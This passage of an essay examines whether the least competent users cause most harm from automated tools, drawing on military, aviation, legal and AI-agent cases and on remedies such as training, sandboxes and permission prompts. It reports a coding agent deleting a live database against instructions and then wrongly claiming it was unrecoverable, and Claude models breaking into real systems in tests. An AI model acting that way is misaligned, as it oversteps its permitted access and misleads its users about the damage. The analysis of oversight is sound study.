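In the earlier example of 100 operators with equal output, if no operator would recognise 50 of the tool's 500 errors, all 50 would get through, and the operators would catch the other 450 at their usual rates. The total would rise from 47.5 uncaught errors to about 93, and the weak users' share would fall from 53% to 30%. Replacing all ten weak users with strong users would then prevent only about 20 of the 93.

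The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which takes an insurer's view, puts the market share of the three largest providers at 80%. It also gives two reasons why the danger may be smaller than this suggests. Each provider has several families of models that fail in different ways, and most developers keep a backup with another provider. A backup is useful when a model stops working, but less so when it makes errors that go unnoticed, because nobody will think of switching.

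Switching may not help much if different companies' models make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. Their errors were strongly correlated (0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Possible reasons include overlapping training data and similar training methods.

That correlation is less alarming than it looks. When something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they worked independently. Hard questions are the ones that many models get wrong, so some overlap in their errors is inevitable. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the general point that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent models.

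People share errors too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts a well-known experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested whether programmers who write the same program separately make different mistakes. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the errors were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, and again found many shared failures. Both results undermine the earlier calculation in which an author and a reviewer let through only 10% of errors, because more will get through if both tend to miss the same ones.

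Shared errors change how failures cluster as well as the size of the risk. If ten operators each have a 5% chance of a serious failure and fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is about 40%. If they can only fail together, because they all accept the same wrong answer, the chance is 5%, but then all ten fail at once. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but ten simultaneous failures could be worse than ten separate ones, for instance if hospitals depend on each other for help in a crisis.

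Sharing a tool can also make people more accurate. In the experiments in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), AI advice reduced people's errors on questions with objective answers. It also made their choices more alike, even though the AI tended to tell each of them what they wanted to hear. But Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared decision rule can be the best choice for each organisation and still leave society worse off than a mixture of less accurate, independent judgements. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits them with the first formal treatment of the problem.

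The same issue arises when companies use AI to check AI. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a model that tends not to generate a given kind of security flaw will, for the same reasons, tend not to detect or test for it. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models improve, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. At the company He and colleagues studied, automated reviewers took over much of the checking. These reviewers may be good at finding ordinary slips, including many that a weak developer would have missed, but they would miss the mistakes they share with the AI that wrote the code, whoever the developer was.

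## Recorded failures: the operator, the design or the organisation?

When an automated system does serious harm, an inquiry can usually find somebody who might have stopped it. The weakest-operator argument treats that person's incompetence as the cause. Recorded failures allow a rough test of this argument if we ask whether a more competent operator would have prevented the harm and, if so, why the operator wasn't more competent. If an employer cut the training, the next person in the job will have the same weakness.

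### The case against blaming individuals

The psychologist James Reason distinguished two ways of explaining accidents: a person approach, which blames the individual closest to the error, and a system approach, which considers everything that contributed. Reason (2000) objected that the person approach "isolates unsafe acts from their system context" and so obscures how often the best people make the worst mistakes. His premise was that errors "are to be expected, even in the best organizations", as quoted in the healthcare article *It is time to talk about people*.

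James Reason compared an organisation's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. Harm gets through when the holes line up. The operator is often the last slice, so an accident tends to look like the operator's fault even though every earlier safeguard also failed.

In *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, Dekker opposes what he calls the Bad Apple Theory, the view that the system is basically safe apart from a few unreliable individuals. People who hold this view therefore try to improve safety through selection, training and discipline. According to *Two Views of ‘Human Error’*, a chapter of Dekker's *Field Guide*, they also believe that human error causes more than two-thirds of accidents. The weakest-operator argument is related to this theory, though its proponents accept that the tool makes mistakes too.

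Dekker prefers the example of Paul Fitts and his colleague Jones, who studied American cockpits just after the Second World War. Pilots kept confusing the wing flap handle with the landing gear handle, because the two looked and felt the same and were next to each other. A careful pilot might make this mistake less often, but changing the shape of one handle would help every pilot.

ValuJet Flight 592 is a harder case. Oxygen generators in its hold caught fire after it left Miami, and the crash killed 110 people. Mechanics at a maintenance contractor had shipped the generators without safety caps, and prosecutors charged them. The editor of an aviation magazine approved, arguing that people need some fear of prosecution to do their jobs properly. Dekker replies that no caps were available in Miami. The work card also required hurried mechanics, many of them Spanish speakers, to distinguish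 generators that had "expired" (passed their service life) from those that were "expended" (already used up). A better mechanic might have refused to sign the job off, but would still have had no caps to fit.

Dekker goes further than this example requires when he calls it "a complete illusion" that an organisation can both punish and learn. Reason wanted a "just culture", in which people agree on which acts are blameless and which are blameworthy, so some acts would still be blameworthy. The malpractice records also show that some doctors carry a much higher risk than their colleagues, so some individuals are unreliable, even if they cause a small part of the total harm.

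The system approach is also hard to disprove. Dekker himself points out that the causes of an accident spread like cracks in a window, and that the investigator decides when to stop following them. Someone determined to clear the operator can always trace the accident further back, to a manager and then to a budget. It is more useful to change one thing at a time and ask what a better operator would have done with the same tool and employer, and what the same operator would have done with better ones.

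Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, offer a framework for this. They wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They sort the causes of over-reliance into three levels:

- **User:** what people know about the technology, how much experience they have, and how far they trust it and themselves.
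- **Technical design:** how the system works, what its interface looks like and what feedback it gives.
- **Organisation:** training, procedures, staffing and rules about when to use the system.

The levels overlap, because an employer's training decides much of what a user knows.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The fullest public account of what went wrong with Patriot comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the system since the late 1970s.

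Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an older system for defending against a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower and more crowded airspace, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. Its automatic mode also gives operators few opportunities to influence a decision.

At first, the Army told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot had to intercept ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to manage every step, so crews needed the automation. The Army came to trust it more than it deserved. By 2002, official guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to Kahn and colleagues.

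During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot units fired on 11 targets. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Three airmen died (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*).

Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. A crew who knew that the system sometimes mistook aircraft for missiles might have looked for other evidence, if there was time.

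After this, some units kept their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode without firing, and commanders would get a second look before anyone returned the launchers to ready.

Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who was in charge of several batteries, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor had no ballistic missile to hit, and its seeker locked on to the F/A-18 instead.

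A more competent tactical director could have prevented this by recognising that the order was in effect an order to fire. Hawley doesn't know whether the director was unaware of the batteries' mode or forgot it under pressure. An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for a different reason, that the director should have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley attributed the recommendation to hindsight and thought it unfair, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

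The design made the mistake easy because the launcher status that crews were using as a safety catch also worked as a trigger. The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). With that control on, the director's order alone would not have launched anything.

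Requiring human consent does not always prevent mistaken attacks, though. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target.

### Who made the crews incompetent?

The Army board called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to "such a limited standard". This is close to the weakest-operator argument, but the Army itself had set that standard.

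Training consisted largely of what the board called "rote drills". Crews became good at these fixed routines and came to believe that this made them ready for combat. Commanders encouraged the belief by testing them on the same drills. Tests of the equipment had repeatedly shown that Patriot misclassified targets, but the crews' training did not cover this. Hawley describes a culture of "trusting the system without question".

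The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts. After the 1991 war it had reduced its crews' experience and training. Its personnel system then moved people to new jobs before they became proficient. Hawley estimates that even basic competence takes several years of full-time work.

This suggests that better training would have helped. Hawley recommended it, but doubts that any training can make people reliable supervisors of a system that rarely needs them. The general who ordered the study described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Even after the Army changed its training, crews made the same kind of mistakes when tests didn't follow the script.

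If he is right, the weakest-operator argument is only partly true of Patriot. A skilled crew would do better than an unskilled one, but most skilled people could not reliably do the job as the Army had designed it.

Hawley isn't a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper and the shootdowns proved him right. The boards' reports are classified, so outsiders depend heavily on his description of them. But his main conclusions have some independent support. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also recommended giving operators more control and training them on confusing situations that include surprises.

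### The Navy's opposite mistake

The US Navy's Aegis system does a similar job to Patriot from ships and can also fire without human action. Kahn and colleagues contrast the two because the Navy staffed and trained its crews to rely more on human judgement. Several qualified sailors work on identifying each aircraft, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode.

In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system, Aegis, had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military one descending. The crew was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before.

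A crew who simply believed the computer would have held their fire. Greater skill might also have helped, but reading from a display whether an aircraft is climbing or descending takes no rare expertise. Stress and the expectation of an attack seem to explain the mistake better than a lack of skill does.

The comparison between the two services is suggestive at best. The shootdowns happened 15 years apart and under different conditions, and Patriot had to deal with ballistic missiles. Kahn and colleagues also illustrate the Navy's scepticism about its equipment with a training manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shootdown. The manual may therefore reflect what the Navy learned from the disaster more than how it trained the crew. It also isn't especially cautious. Sailors who follow it must assume that an aircraft is an enemy if time is short and the aircraft doesn't give the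 correct electronic identification.

### Drivers who need no exam

Missile crews have to qualify, but drivers don't have to pass an exam to use Tesla's Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed while they supervise. Drivers often learn what it can do by using it, and new features arrive as software updates with written notes.

In the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. An attentive driver would probably have seen the trailer, so this looks like an operator failure.

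But users who know they should pay attention don't always do so. In the weeks before that crash, Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tried Autopilot and wrote in an email that he had missed exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". He added that he knew this was not a recommended use.

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, examined nearly a thousand crashes and found that "foreseeable driver misuse" had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal ones. It also concluded that the design of Tesla's Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. A manufacturer that can predict how people will misuse its product can design against that misuse.

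In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and sent them a software update that made the alerts more prominent and suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla added no training, and drivers could easily skip the update's notes. NHTSA opened an investigation into the update in April 2024.

Autopilot fits the weakest-operator argument better than Patriot does, because Tesla sells it to the public without testing drivers' competence. But the crash counts can't show whether the least competent drivers caused most of the harm, or whether the same people would have crashed less without Autopilot.

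### A catch rate that Boeing assumed

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had new software called MCAS, which was meant to prevent a stall by pushing the nose down but activated when it shouldn't have. Pilots could override it, in keeping with Boeing's tradition of giving them final authority, but Boeing had not explained the new software to them well.

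Boeing had judged how dangerous a malfunction would be by assuming that pilots would respond in a particular way. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilots' actual responses "did not match the assumptions". In effect, Boeing had counted on crews to catch malfunctions more often than they did. An error like this can make a design look safer than it is, even if the machine's own failure rate is estimated correctly.

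Some pilots might have coped. A third flight with the same problem narrowly avoided crashing, but one case can't show how much the crew's skill contributed. The pilots on the other flights most obviously lacked knowledge of the tool, which Boeing was in the best position to provide. A manufacturer can make even trained airline pilots, whom nobody would call the weakest operators, novices at one part of an aircraft.

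### The Post Office and its computer

The UK Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, showed money missing from branches when none was. The Post Office prosecuted the sub-postmasters who ran those branches. Kahn and colleagues put the number of wrongful prosecutions at 736. The Post Office's reliance on Horizon was an extreme case of automation bias, although the software contained no AI.

A more competent sub-postmaster could have done little about this. Careful bookkeeping doesn't correct a fault in someone else's software, and a complaint is no use if the people hearing it think the computer can't be wrong. Those people preferred to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters had turned to theft and fraud. A more sceptical investigator would have seen that so many apparent thieves at once was evidence of a software fault.

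The Post Office's managers and investigators were also operators of Horizon, since they acted on its figures. The case therefore fits the weakest-operator argument if the weak operators were the people in charge. But selecting better branch staff would have changed nothing, and a researcher quoted by Kahn and colleagues called the affair a "gross failure of management".

### Invented cases in court filings

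Chatbots sometimes make up legal precedents, and people cite them in court filings. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. Hicks (2026) recounts the case in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, written for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records.

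Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations in legal filings. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The database is large enough to examine who makes these mistakes.

Most of the American entries in the database involve people representing themselves. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 such entries on 12 October. Self-represented people accounted for 885 of them (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The split has barely changed. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) put it at about 60 to 40 in June, and the database showed much the same a year before.

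Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms had 25 lawyers or fewer. Half of the firms were solo practices, though her list also included two firms with more than a thousand lawyers each. Many American lawyers work alone or in small firms, so the 90% may partly reflect how common such firms are. Pfefferkorn blames heavy workloads, a lack of support and companies that oversell their legal AI tools.

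Almost any of these operators could have prevented the error by looking up the case. The Free Law Project has a free tool for this, and lawyers learn to do it as students. So the lawyers failed mostly by not checking, although many hadn't understood that AI tools invent cases. For people without a lawyer, the failure was closer to real incompetence. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes them as the least able to spot an invented case, because they lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can make cases up. They may also have the most to gain from AI, since many can't afford a lawyer.

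In court, opposing lawyers, clerks and the judge can catch errors that a filing's author misses, but sometimes they all fail. Charlotin's database lists a Georgia case from May 2026 in which both a prosecutor and a judge relied on invented precedents. The state's supreme court threw out the trial court's order.

The problem now seems to be shrinking. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He largely credits better AI and told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". If he is right about the cause, the improvement came mostly from better tools, not more competent users.

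But newer models haven't always produced fewer false citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight successive versions of ChatGPT. About 25% of the citations were false in the earliest versions, 1.23% in the best version from mid-2024, and 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which are harder to check. The tests don't cover 2026, so they don't contradict the recent decline.

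Some errors may also have become harder to notice. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models, which cited only real cases, sometimes relied on decisions that courts had since set aside, dropped good arguments or conceded points needlessly. Anyone can learn to check whether a cited decision exists, but it takes a lawyer who knows the client's case to notice a needless concession. As AI makes fewer of the errors that anyone can check for, the gap between weak and strong users could widen, which would make premise 2 (that less competent people catch fewer errors) more important.

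### A deleted database and a misconfigured test

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent when the agent deleted his live database, even though he had told it to make no changes. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

An experienced programmer would probably have kept the agent away from live data. But Replit, which sold the agent to people who weren't programmers, could have built in the same precaution. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, said that the deletion should never have been possible, and announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones. Lemkin gave a clear instruction and noticed the error quickly, but he couldn't have caught it beforehand because the agent had permission to act without asking.

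Experts can make similar mistakes with worse consequences. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company also faulted the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real.

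People who run security tests on advanced AI are not among its least competent users, since employers would not normally give such dangerous work to a beginner. But because they use powerful models for dangerous tasks, a small mistake in the set-up can do more damage than a beginner's worst mistake.

### What the cases have in common

The weakest-operator argument is right that, in nearly every case, somebody close to the event could have prevented it by knowing or noticing more. But missile crews, airline pilots, lawyers and AI specialists are not the least skilled people in their fields, and only the drivers and the self-represented litigants resemble the untrained public the argument is about.

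Operators often lacked knowledge of the tool, even when they were good at the task. The tactical director overlooked what the launchers would do in automatic mode, the 737 pilots had not received a proper explanation of MCAS, and some lawyers didn't know that a chatbot could invent a precedent. In the Patriot and Boeing cases, the organisation had the information the operators needed but left them without it.

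Recorded failures don't show how often weak operators cause harm. A failure is recorded only if nobody stopped it, so every recorded failure will include an operator who missed something. The many occasions when a driver took the wheel in time, or a lawyer deleted a fake case before filing, go unrecorded. Studying failures alone would therefore make it look as if no operator ever catches an error.

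People also choose cases for a purpose. Kahn and colleagues picked theirs to illustrate the user, the design and the organisation in turn, so counting the cases can't show which level causes the most trouble. Famous disasters are unusual almost by definition. Once people know how an event ended, the warning signs also look more obvious than they were at the time.

Two of the 11 Patriot engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The 18% also excludes every friendly aircraft that the crews correctly did not engage.

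There are enough recorded court filings to calculate a rate, but nobody knows how many people used AI without getting caught. Suppose self-represented Americans had filed 10,000 documents written with AI and lawyers had filed 40,000. The 885 recorded cases involving self-represented people would then be 8.9% of their filings, and the lawyers' 587 would be 1.5% of theirs. If the totals were swapped, the rates would be 2.2% and 5.9%, and the lawyers would be the weaker operators.

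## What lowers the risk: training, limits on access, and design

Nobody knows whether lawyers or people representing themselves cite more invented cases per filing, so a court that wanted fewer invented citations couldn't tell which group to train or restrict. It wouldn't need to know if it used software to look up the citations in every filing. Anyone who gives people a powerful tool can similarly train the operators, limit who has access, design the tool so that mistakes do less harm, or stop relying on the operators to check its output.

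### Training people on the tool's failures

Practice improves skill at a task, but it is unlikely to stop people from neglecting a gauge, since those who do usually know how to read it. People who are warned that a tool is sometimes wrong still don't know when it is wrong, and each correct output makes the warning easier to forget.

Letting people experience the tool's failures works better. In one experiment, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though the training might not fully prevent complacency. The sample was small, but the later spacecraft experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, in which students had seen the aid fail early on, is consistent with this result.

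Teaching people about automation bias may prevent only one kind of error. In Skitka's experiment with pilots and co-pilots, students who had learned about the bias followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many events that the aid didn't announce. A trained person can check an instruction, but nothing prompts them to look when the aid gives no alert.

An employer could keep planting errors after the training ends. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Someone has to make the planted errors realistic and remove them afterwards. The errors also have to vary, because people can learn to pass a familiar test, as the Patriot crews did with their drills.

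Training can also make people too suspicious. Suppose a tool makes 500 errors in 10,000 outputs, and a course raises an operator's catch rate by ten percentage points and their spoil rate by one. The operator now corrects 50 more errors but spoils 95 more right answers. The work is less accurate overall, though the course may still be worthwhile if an uncaught error does much more harm than a spoiled answer.

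Recent trials of AI-literacy training have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a course improved how students regulated their use of a chatbot in a science task. It also cites a 2025 experiment by Puppart and Aru in which students who read a short text about how ChatGPT works and its limits did not rely significantly less on its wrong answers, and ignored more of its right ones.

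In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people learned about language models by role-playing how one is trained. They scored higher on an AI-literacy scale than a control group (55.2 against 51.4), with the largest gain in data literacy. But they scored about the same as the control group on recognising AI persuasion. An employer who tested only what staff knew about AI would have called this course a success without learning whether staff could catch an AI's mistakes.

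Training may help professionals more than laypeople. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, and other work suggesting larger gains when doctors also get AI-literacy training. Doctors already have the medical knowledge to judge an answer, so a course on the tool may supply what they lack, but it can't do that for someone who doesn't know that bromide is toxic.

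### Making people answer for their decisions

People who know how to check but don't bother may need motivation more than training. In a separate experiment with 181 people, published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found less automation bias among participants who were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on professional airline pilots, it had no significant effect on their errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and it may be because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more. Pilots are also already responsible for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter could probably add little to their sense of accountability.

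Accountability can even encourage over-reliance. The Canadian judges and lawyers who used risk software to protect themselves were responding to accountability. A developer whose manager counts pull requests also has a reason to check less.

### Licences and staged permissions

Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users of automated systems. Aviation already has demanding ones. Besides a licence, an airline pilot needs a type rating, which certifies them for a particular model of aircraft. Training pilots on a second type is expensive, so most fly only one, which may help explain why some airlines use a single type.

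There is some reason to tie permission to a particular tool. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system carried a baseline of trust over to other systems that might be less capable. Someone used to a very good AI model might likewise trust a weaker one too much. But companies update AI models far more often than aircraft, so a type rating for a chatbot could be out of date within months. A licence also doesn't help when the manufacturer withholds what the operator needs to know. The 737 MAX pilots were qualified, but they hadn't been given the information they needed about MCAS.

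The mammography experiment gives a rough idea of what restricting a tool to experts would achieve. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that the radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, meant to make the system seem credible, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. At that 30% error rate, inexperienced readers would rate about 62% of mammograms correctly and very experienced ones about 71%. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong and people responded to them in the same way, the figures would be about 77% and 80%. So the benefit of restricting access shrinks from nearly ten percentage points to about four as the tool improves.

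The harm from restricting access depends on who would have benefited from the tool. In the customer-support study, licensing only top performers would have limited the assistant to the people who did not benefit from it. In Kenya, a similar rule would have protected the struggling business owners, who earned less with AI advice. A regulator would have to know in advance whether the tool would help or harm weaker performers.

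A ban also leaves people with whatever help they had before. If a court forbids the use of chatbots, someone who can't afford a lawyer still won't have one.

Staged permissions exclude fewer people. A new user could start with actions that are easy to undo and get wider permissions after catching enough planted errors. Catching errors is a better criterion than length of use, because long experience with a tool may reflect trust in it more than skill at checking it.

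Users can get around such limits if the software lets them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without an approval prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of those rules effectively allowed any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

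### Hard limits in the cockpit

Airbus and Boeing have opposite approaches to pilots' mistakes. An Airbus has "hard" limits, which stop the pilot from making manoeuvres that would damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control. A Boeing has "soft" limits, which warn the pilot, who can override them.

Hard limits suit the least able pilot because they cap the damage any pilot's mistake can do. They also stop a very good pilot who has a sound reason to exceed them. Airlines have flown both Airbus and Boeing aircraft safely for decades, so safety records don't settle which company's approach is better. Kahn and colleagues conclude that either can work if the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it clearly. Boeing didn't meet that standard with MCAS.

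The crash of an Airbus, Air France Flight 447, shows the main danger of protecting pilots. In June 2009, over the Atlantic, ice on parts of the aircraft made its speed readings inconsistent, and the autopilot switched off. Without reliable speeds, the aircraft also lost the protection that normally prevents a stall. The crew then flew it into a stall and didn't recover, even though an automated voice was calling "stall". All 228 people on board died.

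After the crash, critics argued that Airbus's approach had made pilots too dependent on automation and eroded their skill. The automation made stalls rare, so pilots had little experience of them. The explanation is plausible, but the crash alone can't prove it. Kahn and colleagues also blame a flood of alerts that made it very hard to work out what was happening, which might have defeated even a crew with excellent manual skills.

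If a protection can stop working in an emergency, an operator who is out of practice may have to take over, which is the problem Bainbridge described. An airline can reduce this problem with regular simulator practice, but a chatbot user has no simulator and nobody to pay for the practice time.

Some design changes don't involve this trade-off. Kahn and colleagues attribute Hawaii's false ballistic missile alert partly to a drop-down menu whose options weren't clearly distinct. Making the options clearer would not have made anyone less skilled.

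### Making an AI agent's mistakes reversible

A sandbox is the closest thing to a hard limit for an AI agent. It is an isolated environment where the agent can't reach anything it might damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. This upkeep tempts people to give the agent more access than it needs.

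If an agent's actions are reversible, the operator doesn't have to catch a mistake before it happens. Jason Lemkin, for example, recovered the database an agent had deleted. Backups help weak users even if they approve everything the agent proposes, as long as the damage is visible. They help much less with an unnoticed error in a calculation, because people only restore a backup when they know something went wrong.

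Some actions can't be undone, such as sending a secret file to a stranger. For these, Claude Code has rules that its automated check is designed never to waive. A user who still wants to take such an action must run it personally or leave the mode that uses the check. This is a compromise between the Airbus and Boeing approaches, because the limit is firm but the user can bypass it.

### Why explanations often fail

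Limits don't help much when the tool gives advice and the user decides what to do with it. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance on advice into two groups. Some make users consider the evidence themselves, for instance by asking them to make their own decision first. Others try to show how reliable the system is, by explaining its answers or stating how certain it is.

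*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total. It concluded that explaining an AI system's output may make the system more acceptable to users but is often not enough to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Explanations are meant to protect weak users, but those that are too technical, too demanding or too simple can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

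The review left out conference papers, where much of the research on computer interfaces appears, but other work reaches similar conclusions. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations alone did not reduce over-reliance. It also notes that researchers have mostly tested remedies on decisions with a right answer, and much less on tasks such as writing, where people want to work without interruption.

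An explanation can help if it makes checking easier. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations stopped people from blindly accepting wrong advice only when checking became easier or more worthwhile than trusting. For example, a link to the exact sentence in a contract lets a reader check a claim in seconds, while a paragraph arguing for the claim adds reading without making it easier to check. Even a link has risks. In the dermatology experiment, physicians thought that a source supported the system's wrong answer.

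*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows that a more detailed display can seem to help without improving people's judgment. It compared four displays by how often people followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice. The rate rose from 61.8% when people saw only the AI's overall advice to 66.9% when they also saw a breakdown of the advice and explanations. But this was because people followed the AI more often, and they were no better at telling correct advice from wrong.

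In the published figures, people overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. If the four groups were of similar size, these figures imply that about 75% of the advice was right, so someone who followed all of it would have scored about 75%, well above the best group. People overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, so they were only a little better than chance at telling wrong advice from right.

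How an AI presents its advice can also affect strong and weak users differently. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public recruited online, on questions about tutoring. When the AI showed only a wrong label, the tutors ended up wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. When it gave written reasoning without highlighting the relevant text, the two groups did not differ significantly. Employers shouldn't assume that experts will keep the same advantage when the interface changes, though this result doesn't prove that the gap closed.

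### Deciding first and flagging doubt

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer gives them something to compare it with. In a 2021 experiment with about 200 people, Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other ways of making people think before they accept advice. Together, these measures reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so software companies have little reason to choose them. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others.

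Having users answer before they see the AI's answer also protects only those who can answer correctly on their own. The dermatology physicians answered every question this way. When the AI was wrong, physicians whose first answer was right kept it in 31 of 48 cases. The published counts imply that no physician ended up right in the other 44 cases, where the physician's first answer was also wrong. Weak users' first answers are more often wrong, so this design should help strong users most.

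Showing how certain the AI is could help weak reviewers more, if the stated certainty is accurate. The reviewer who catches 30% of errors and spoils 2% of right answers makes the output of a tool with a 5% error rate slightly less accurate. Suppose the tool flags 1,000 of its 10,000 outputs as doubtful, and these contain 400 of its 500 errors. If the reviewer checks only the flagged outputs, they correct 120 errors and spoil 12 right answers, so accuracy rises from 95% to about 96.1%. Accuracy improves without any gain in the reviewer's skill because errors are more common among the flagged outputs.

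The other 100 errors get through unchecked. If the tool is confidently wrong about something dangerous, this arrangement will hide the mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues found that simply displaying an AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, and people may need to be told which outputs to check rather than left to interpret a percentage.

### Who reads the permission prompts?

Permission prompts are the usual human check on an AI agent. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of them. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem to pay more attention when a question is less routine.

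To measure what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. They rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline similar to those in the old monitoring experiments.

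Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated check, a separate AI system that reviews each action. It blocked 89% of them. The published counts show how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. The testers added little because they caught only 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. People might do better if they saw only a few doubtful commands, but this experiment didn't test that.

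Anthropic makes the product and wants users to let it work for longer, so it has an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose if something went wrong, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Because the planted commands were all dangerous, a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and the comparison doesn't show how often either side would block a safe command.

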